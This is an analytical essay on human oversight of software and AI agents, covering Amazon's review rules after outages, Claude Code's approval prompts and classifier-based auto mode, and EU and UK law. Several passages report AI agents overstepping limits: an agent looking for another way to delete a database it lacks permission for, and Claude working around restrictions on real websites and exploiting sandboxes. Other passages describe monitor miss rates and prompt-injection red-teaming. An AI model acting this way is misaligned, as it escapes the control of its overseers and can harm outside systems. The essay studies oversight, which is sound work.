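Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset", according to Business Insider's report on the internal documents. It covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change before releasing it and use an internal tool for documenting and approving changes. Senior managers had to audit their teams' changes.

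The first two requirements are forms of prior approval, and the audits are a form of periodic review. All three applied regardless of how an engineer had written the code, so nobody had to decide whether a change was "AI-assisted" or trust engineers to declare it.

According to the documents, two-person checks had also been missing or bypassed, so Amazon's new rule partly required what engineers should already have been doing. Knight Capital had a similar gap in 2012, when no second technician checked the installation that went wrong. If a check was missing at Amazon, review may never have begun, but bypassing a check is closer to decay, because the rule stayed in force while practice weakened. The published accounts don't show how common either problem was or how long it had lasted.

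The audits addressed this weakness most directly, because they gave managers a reason to notice a skipped review. But an audit that only checks for two names on every change would show that reviews took place, but not whether the reviewers could spot an error.

A second reviewer helps most if either reviewer can block a change and the two don't overlook the same things. Amazon's reviewers would not have been fully independent, because they worked from the same documentation and each knew that someone else was checking.

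The extra reviews would also have taken up a lot of engineers' time. Amazon doesn't publish how often it changes these systems, but suppose each of the 335 had five changes a day and each review took 15 minutes:

- reviews: 335 × 5 × 2 = 3,350 a day
- time: 3,350 × 0.25 = about 838 hours a day

That is the full working day of about 105 engineers. Amazon had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Several of its engineers had told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units dealing with more incidents that needed a rapid response. Amazon disputed that the cuts had caused more outages. Whether or not they did, a firm that is cutting staff will find a rule like this harder to keep up.

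### Which claims rest on documents

The best-known claim about Amazon's response is that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Financial Times reported this and attributed it to Treadwell's briefing note for the 10 March meeting, which the newspaper had seen.

In a statement, Amazon said reports of "new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools" were false. The day after the meeting, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Proceed with caution* that the company had also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

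| Claim | Basis | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro deleted a live environment in December | Financial Times report | Blames misconfigured permissions |
| AWS requires peer review for production access | Amazon's own statement | Confirmed |
| AI-assisted changes were part of a "trend of incidents" | Briefing note seen by the Financial Times | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
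| Senior engineers must approve juniors' AI-assisted changes | The same note | Denied |
| Two reviewers for each change to about 335 systems | Internal documents seen by Business Insider | Not addressed in the March statement |

Amazon's denial is consistent with the 90-day reset, because the reset applies to everyone who changes a critical system, not specifically to engineers who use AI. But it contradicts the report of senior sign-off. The Financial Times had a document, which is usually stronger evidence than a company's statement about itself. However, the newspaper paraphrased the sign-off requirement instead of quoting it, and the document was a briefing note written before a meeting, so it may describe a plan that managers later dropped.

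Particle's *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* offers weak evidence for that explanation, because Particle summarises other outlets' news. It says someone edited the references to generative AI out of the meeting material. Such an edit would also fit a less innocent explanation, in which Amazon was still concerned about AI but stopped putting that concern in writing. Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

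Other publications repeated the sign-off requirement as fact. The Decoder described senior engineers as human filters for AI-generated code, while noting that Amazon had always had ordinary code reviews. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, reports Amazon's account of the wiki but not its denial of the new reviews. It also recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes to critical systems. Amazon is a doubtful example of a company following that advice, though the advice may be good.

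The two-reviewer rule is better supported, since it appears in internal documents and Amazon's statement doesn't contradict it. It counts as a human review requirement that followed automated failures, although AI played only a small part in those failures.

### What happened when the 90 days ended

If the 90 days began on the date of the meeting, they ended on 8 June 2026. Amazon has not announced whether it extended the extra reviews, replaced them or let them lapse, and no press report appears to have established which happened.

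Treadwell had promised longer-lasting automatic safeguards. If Amazon finished them and they now block the errors that the reviewers were looking for, they have replaced the extra review. If the reviews stopped without a replacement, the rule expired as planned, which wouldn't show whether the reviewers had grown careless. Some teams may instead have kept the second reviewer out of habit or caution, which outsiders would be even less likely to hear about.

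An end date forces someone to decide whether to keep the extra reviews, whereas Citigroup left its emergency price threshold unreviewed for more than two years. Ninety days may also be short enough for reviewers to stay alert, and engineers accept the extra work more easily when they know it will end.

With a fixed end date, the rule can expire before the automatic safeguards meant to replace it are ready. Amazon could instead have tied the end of the rule to evidence that the safeguards worked, such as a test in which they had to block deliberately faulty changes that engineers submit. Nothing public indicates that it did, or that it measured how many faulty changes the second reviewer had caught. Without that number, Amazon would have trouble knowing how much protection it lost when the rule ended.

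But other changes during the 90 days encouraged faster coding. In April the retail business adopted six principles for building software with AI. According to a Business Insider article that newscontroller (2026) reposted, the principles called for a balance of speed, cost and control, and were part of a wider effort to speed up coding.

Some employees were meanwhile running AI agents on pointless tasks to climb Kirorank, an unofficial leaderboard of AI use. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing and tells engineers to use their judgment* that Amazon shut it down in May. These tasks may not have produced code to review. Still, a company that rewards heavy AI use while adding reviewers increases both the number of changes and the time each one takes.

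### Brandwine's case against repeated approval

In the month the 90 days ended, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued that human approval is a poor way to control AI agents. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes him as saying that people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions start well, then do an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

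Brandwine bases this on normalization of deviance, which he has spoken about since 2017. His example is a nurse in an emergency department who responds to every alarm on the first day. After weeks of false alarms, the nurse responds less reliably and eventually misses a real emergency.

The example is plausible, but the long-term studies described earlier had mixed results. They don't show that decline is always quick, or even that it always happens. The Next Web's article includes no approval data from Amazon, though such data exist for other agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code.

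Brandwine's argument is also narrower than some of the coverage implied. CXM's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond 'Human in the Loop'* (2026) concludes that people who approve AI decisions at any meaningful volume are only rubber-stamping, but that is the trade publication's wording, not his. *Smaller Batches Sharper Eyes*, a blog post by ppb1701, argues more carefully that people are bad at watching a long stream of similar events for the one that matters, but not bad at judgment. An engineer who reads two or three changes to a checkout system in a day has a very different task from one who approves hundreds of an agent's commands. Brandwine's remarks are therefore not a judgment on the 90-day rule, or evidence that Amazon had dropped it.

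### Accountability for the whole workflow

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end", meaning that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does, including steps that nobody approved. If an agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, its owner is responsible. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so Amazon can tell from its logs whether an agent acted on its owner's behalf or the owner acted directly.

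Accountability alone doesn't prevent damage, because it takes effect afterward. The protection comes from automatic limits, and Brandwine described several layers of them. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions. Each agent has a maximum set of permissions, which software narrows further to fit the task and the user's intent. He did not claim that any of these limits were foolproof.

In one of his examples, which closely resembles the December outage, an agent asked to upgrade a database can become fixated on deleting and recreating it, and if it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do it. He said Amazon got much better results by also telling the agent why it may not do something, such as that it would disrupt live systems. If agents tend to behave this way, Amazon's earlier point that any tool could have caused the December outage is true but incomplete. An explanation works only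 if the agent acts on it, so a hard block is safer for an action as drastic as deleting a live environment.

Under this approach, blame can still fall on the person nearest the machine, a problem Green raised about human oversight. IBM has warned that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", and it wants people to be accountable at every stage of development instead. But end-to-end accountability can also shift blame onto an engineer who did not choose the agent, set its permissions or decide how quickly to deploy it. Amazon called both the December outage and the AI-linked one in March user error, but in both cases it also changed its own systems or guidance, which suggests that the engineers involved were only part of the cause.

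Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells AI agents, and customers get less work out of agents when they must approve every step. Brandwine said the company weighs the danger of untested software against "the risk of falling behind". *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026) reports that Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said in November that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to be bold in deploying AI.

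CXM treats similar statements from Google, Microsoft and IBM as a sign of consensus. Those companies also sell AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from independent researchers would be. But Amazon had just lost millions of orders to its own outages, so it had good reason to want controls that work. The experiments with planted errors also support Brandwine's doubts about reviewers, though not his account of rapid decline.

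### What Amazon has told its engineers since

Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, took a different position from Brandwine in July. He told Fortune (2026) that AI coding tools make careful code review more important than ever, because someone has to catch the model's mistakes. "You can't say to the regulator, oh, AI made a mistake," he said. Both could be right, because Vogels was talking about reading code and Brandwine about approving actions. But when an agent writes a program and then runs it, both kinds of review are possible, and a company has to decide at which stage a person should check the agent's work.

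On 27 October Amazon published a memo to its engineers about its revised guideline on their role. In the memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) says that engineers should learn to use AI as soon as possible but that Amazon should judge them by long-term results. Terkowitz calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures, disconnected from what matters, and says that turning such measures into targets could do harm.

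This is a sound warning for anyone checking whether review still works, because an engineer can meet a review quota without reading the code. But Terkowitz writes in the memo that the numerical measures have tracked useful results well so far, and that managers may keep using them with care.

Osmonbekov's report on the memo mentions no requirement for a second reviewer. The omission is weak evidence that Amazon has no such requirement, since one would not expect a guideline about engineers' roles to include release rules for critical systems. The memo's writers say they avoided defining good practice with AI because they expected any definition to look out of date within a year and did not want to fix the company's methods in place.

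The same reasoning could justify letting a review rule expire after 90 days. It also makes it harder for engineers and people outside Amazon to know which checks are supposed to be in place at a given time. That matters more as releases speed up. In November, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that an AWS team called Velocity Labs had taken an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

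## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

Many AI coding agents ask for a programmer's permission before they change a file or run a command, and each prompt is a small case of prior approval. A busy user may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, so the companies that make the agents can collect the kind of data Brandwine's argument lacked.

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, began replacing most of these prompts with automatic review by a second AI model. In Anthropic's own test, people had blocked 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the model 89%.

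Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the original prompts as "purposefully conservative" default settings, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records them as a product feature. They were not a response to a disaster or a regulator. Users could turn them off, so they were a weaker commitment than Amazon's two-reviewer rule.

### How an agent asks permission

In manual mode, Claude Code can read a project's files without approval. Before it changes a file or runs a command, the software pauses and shows the programmer the proposed edit or command. The programmer can approve it, approve it and stop further prompts of that kind, or refuse.

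An approval prompt may reveal little about what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The study examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do, with a few reports involving both.

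Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to a computer), and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

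Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions behind them. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

Anthropic thinks the rise in automatic approval reflects a change in how experienced users oversee agents, from prior approval to live monitoring, rather than a decay in oversight. It bases this on when users interrupt the agent. Users who approve every step seldom need to interrupt because they can refuse the next one, while users who have turned the prompts off can only watch and step in.

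That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of careful monitoring. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or correct it (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five most common reasons. Experienced users left about 91% of turns alone, and The Decoder concluded that they "don't intervene much more often". Interrupting is also little help when a command can delete a database in a second.

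The comparison has other weaknesses. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

A survey suggests that some users change how they supervise agents, while others just get careless. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. They found that 69.2% interrupt or redirect agents while they work, and 52.3% check the result afterwards. But 33.6% said they had become less careful about prompts over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Only 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, and even that figure may be too high because people tend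 to describe their own habits favorably.

### One dangerous command in each session

For its August comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on a coding study in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, the model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The published totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

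| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89.0%) |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers added almost nothing to the classifier. If either could have vetoed a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat.

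Each tester saw only one planted command, so this fall comes from comparing different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic does not give the number of testers in each group or explain how it chose when the command would appear. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence that review gets worse with repetition, because the researchers knew which command was wrong. Yu and colleagues had no such known error to check against in their GitHub study.

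However, fading attention explains only a small part of the failure, most of which was already present near the start. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143.

### False alarms and missed commands

A reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so the result means little without a false alarm rate. Anthropic does not report one for the testers or the classifier in this test.

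The closest figures come from an earlier version, which Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions that can do little harm, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, run without review. Most others go to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons through the same information before making a final decision.

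Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step nearly eliminates false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff because the product is meant to run without constant interruptions. The miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

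Anthropic says the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and that the classifier can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The August test therefore compares the classifier with people who mostly click through prompts, and doesn't measure how it would compare with an attentive engineer.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they are also a poor guide to how often harm occurs in either mode overall.

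### Whether people do better elsewhere

The testers had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners were more likely to grant permission in an isolated or controlled environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The 13.6% may therefore be too low for people working on their own systems. It could also be too high for an agent's real mistakes, which often look more reasonable than the clearly dangerous command planted in the test.

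Independent researchers have found much higher rates in smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

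Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 approval requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file. One group saw a plain prompt, while another saw the user's original instruction and a statement connecting the request to the agent's earlier steps.

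| Experiment | Unsafe requests | Share that people blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fuller prompt | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The tasks and the people differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Real agents seldom propose anything dangerous, so Anthropic's test is the most realistic of the three in this respect.

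Better information helped, but with the fuller prompt the median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3, and people refused 14.2% of harmless requests instead of 8.3%. At that pace, 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes, which few programmers would tolerate. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and it is uncertain whether arranging those facts better helped further.

Reducing the number of approval prompts may not, on its own, improve oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a reviewer who is getting tired can make an agent less safe. In Yan's study, a model screened out eight harmless actions for one group, leaving 10 prompts instead of 18. That group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the group that saw all 18 prompts. But the study took only about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to get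 tired.

### Rejecting a plan and rejecting a command

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. It interprets these figures as a sign that many users approve single prompts by reflex but pay more attention to other kinds of request.

The 97% approval rate proves little by itself. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approved 99.1% of the requests it received in the company's internal use. They present this as evidence that the reviewer doesn't get in the way. If software can review requests carefully and still approve 99.1% of them, people could do the same and approve 97%. The planted commands are much better evidence that people weren't reading.

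The 39% is hard to interpret because many rejections are probably requests for a different design. In plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes changes before making them. The user can then approve the plan or choose "No, keep planning" and explain what to change. A programmer who prefers another database, for example, might reject a plan without finding anything dangerous in it.

The two rates also have different denominators, so users could be rejecting more commands than plans in total, even though they reject a much larger share of plans. If a user answers 50 command prompts for each plan, then over 100 plans they would reject 150 commands (3% of 5,000) and 39 plans (39% of 100).

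There is still good reason to expect better review of plans, which come up less often and explain more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most approval prompts in real products show a one-line raw command. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often an agent checks in, 11 preferred to hear from the agent at key milestones.

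But a plan can't include a command the agent thinks of later. The auditor example would pass, because "send the auditor a report" is what the user wanted. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A bare "no" to a command doesn't make that distinction. Approving a plan may also end the closer checks, since the first option Claude Code offers is usually to approve the plan and continue with automatic review.

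The 39% shows that users engage with plans, but it does not measure how many bad ones they would catch. To measure that, researchers would need to plant dangerous steps in plans, as Anthropic did with single commands.

### Automatic review becomes the default

Anthropic released automatic review, which it calls auto mode, as a preview on 24 March 2026 and to all Claude Code users on 10 July. From 14 August it was the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. At first, Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider had to turn it on themselves.

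It has since become the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or in VS Code, a popular code editor, according to Anthropic. Some exceptions remain:

- Users who had saved a different default keep it unless they accept an offer to switch.
- Administrators can set another mode for their organisation or turn auto mode off.
- Organisations with the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in manual mode.
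- Sessions that run without a person present also start in manual mode, and the software refuses anything that needs approval unless someone has authorised it in advance.

People can also keep individual checkpoints, such as a team rule that always requires a person's approval before the agent uploads code. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

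Because saved settings were exempt from the new default, people who had chosen "no checks at all" kept it unless they agreed to change, although they had the most to gain from a classifier. The new default mainly affected people who had left the prompts on, including any who actually read them. Some careless users in this group gained protection, because auto mode ignores broad rules such as one that permits every Python command.

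This was an open decision to replace human review, so it isn't a case of decay. But the classifier isn't a hard block in the sense used for trading limits. Users can approve many of the actions it stops, and they can leave auto mode to take the few it never allows, such as sending secrets to outsiders.

Yan tested another alternative, in which people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came up for approval. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action.

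### The maker's interest and shared errors

Anthropic benefits when customers stop approving each step. It reports that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes, and it promotes the mode as a way to leave agents running for hours. In February it had already argued that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company also designed the test, chose the commands and published the result alongside a product launch, though none of this makes its figures wrong.

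Anthropic did pay outsiders to attack the system. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the material it read, and never succeeded while auto mode was on. But such attacks worked only 0.09% of the time on average even with the permission checks off, so most of the protection came from the agent's own resistance rather than the classifier.

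A more technical objection is that the agent and the classifier reviewing its actions may make the same mistakes, since both are Claude models. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. An agent that tries to do this may well have misread the instruction in the same way as the classifier.

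To reduce this risk, Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier, along with the web pages and files the agent has read, so that a bad argument that misled the agent can't also mislead the classifier. The August test provides little evidence of whether this works, because researchers wrote the dangerous commands and no agent had reasoned its way to them. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

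OpenAI's figures for Codex are similar, though they include no comparison with people. Codex's reviewer blocked 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers have misled the reviewer, and that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

They also illustrate how few decisions are left for people. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do limited damage. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. Codex finds another way to proceed after four of the refusals and asks the user about the other three. Someone who gets three questions has time to think about each, but OpenAI hasn't reported how well people answer them.

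In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. The company's published safety data cover only Claude Code. Claude Code users can run a program to see whether it works and often restore an earlier version if it doesn't, but someone whose agent emails the wrong person has no similar way to check the result or undo it.

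## What laws and AI companies now require of people overseeing agents

No law required Claude Code's approval prompts, so Anthropic was free to replace most of them with a classifier. European law requires human oversight of some AI systems, depending mainly on what an organisation uses them for. The most detailed of these duties, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The EU's older data protection law already applies, and a Dutch court has used it to decide when human review is only a formality.

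### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 covers systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. It would probably cover an agent that sorts job applications but not one that repairs an online shop's software, so the duty doesn't apply to most of the coding agents described earlier.

The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a system's provider, the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build in safeguards or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system. Overseers must be able to:

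- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

These are conditions for good review, much like those Sterz and colleagues list. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch or how quickly they must be able to stop the system. EU trading rules are more specific about timing and require alerts within five seconds. A regulator could read "effectively" as requiring evidence that oversight works, but a provider could argue that clear instructions and a working stop button are enough.

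Making overseers aware of automation bias won't eliminate it, and even those who understand it can fail for other reasons, such as deferring to their employer. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, both high-risk uses. They were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce discrimination than one that was not, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

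The AI Act also has a general training duty, which lawmakers amended in July 2026. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the version in EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition that picks people out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

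The word "separately" matters because two reviewers catch more errors when they judge independently. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm 16% of false matches (0.4 × 0.4). If the second sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 40%. The EDPS similarly distinguishes reviewers who work in parallel from those who check a colleague's decision.

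Even this rule specifies the number of reviewers and their qualifications but doesn't require anyone to measure how many false matches they reject. It also has a large exception, since EU or national lawmakers can waive the second person for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. A false match in those settings can lead to an arrest, as it did in Detroit.

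### The postponement

Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU postponed it through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to EUR-Lex, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never have to comply if it made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same. Whether AI agents remain exempt may depend on whether replacing the underlying model, which developers do often, counts as a significant change.

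So no one will know for years whether review under Article 14 lasts. The amendments may at least make the answer easier to find. They let the Commission's AI Office inspect companies it directly supervises, question their staff and order them to keep records. The office must publish its decisions when it finds a violation, whereas the yearly reports US exchanges send to the SEC are confidential.

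### When a reviewer is only a token

Article 22 of the GDPR bars organisations from making significant decisions about people by software alone, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The ban does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, which gives companies a reason to add a reviewer in name only.

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) explains in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that oversight must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how much people are involved and at what stage.

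A dispute between Uber and some of its drivers tested the distinction. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber told an Amsterdam district court that its software only flagged possible fraud. A specialist team then investigated, and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account. The court accepted that this was meaningful human involvement.

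In April 2023 an appeal court disagreed. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers, and that Uber had not shown that the checks by its team in Kraków were much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases where the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and the driver's answers had informed the final decision. It treated the decisions as solely automated (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023) and found a breach of Article 22 for three of the four drivers (BDK Advokati, *Uber judgment*).

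The first court had accepted Uber's description of its procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure made a difference. Of the legal tests in force, the appeal court's comes closest to judging review by its results. But it concerns whether reviewers influence decisions and barely addresses whether they improve them. A team that reversed one in ten closures at random could produce plenty of examples of influence. Courts also apply the test only after somebody sues.

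The largest penalty so far was for a lack of human review rather than for weak review. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, attributes the violation to a "complete absence of human intervention". The original complaint was made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews.

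A fine of that size gives other companies a strong reason to put a person in the process, but less reason to make that person effective unless regulators also examine what reviewers do. Non-binding advice from the EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions. Applied to Uber's Kraków team, this would have meant treating the closures as automated until the company could show otherwise.

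### Britain loosens its rule and asks for human control

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Erskine-Fox, describes the change as a move from a general ban on significant automated decisions to permission with safeguards. An organisation must tell people about such a decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. In practice, this moves much of the human review from before the decision to after it.

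The change has some merit, because a company that is allowed to automate openly has less reason to appoint a token reviewer. But an appeal protects only the people who make one. A decision still counts as solely automated unless human involvement is meaningful, and the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued draft guidance on this in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

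The ICO's draft impact assessment for the guidance cites evidence that organisations implemented meaningful human involvement inconsistently under the older rule, and ICO (2026) gives this as one reason for the update. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the regulator also examined recruitment tools with more than 30 employers, who often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight.

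On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027.

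The proposal does not define "control". It could mean that a person approves what an AI system does, can halt it, or sets its limits in advance. The proposal also does not specify who that person would be or how anyone would test whether the control works, so a government could sign up and cite a stop button that has never been used. Vague wording may be necessary to get many countries to agree, and the independent checks could later fill these gaps if they include tests of the overseers. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), so Parliament is unlikely to define the term first.

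### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in autumn 2026

Two AI companies had to make "control" specific that autumn, after their own models did things they were not supposed to do.

Around the start of September, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new classifier that looks for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it, or unexpectedly get internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched records of recent evaluations and found that models had exploited badly configured sandboxes but had not compromised any outside system.

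In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that a wider search had found more cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

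OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access. It also added a central way to halt models, a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another review before release.

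| Measure | Company | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet in internal evaluations | Anthropic | Hard limit, for as long as the suspension lasts |
| Classifier for escape attempts | Anthropic | Automatic block, then an alert to a person |
| No live internet in frontier training | OpenAI | Hard limit |
| Central halt | OpenAI | Power to interrupt, which software carries out |
| Review before wider use | OpenAI | Prior approval of a model, not of its actions |

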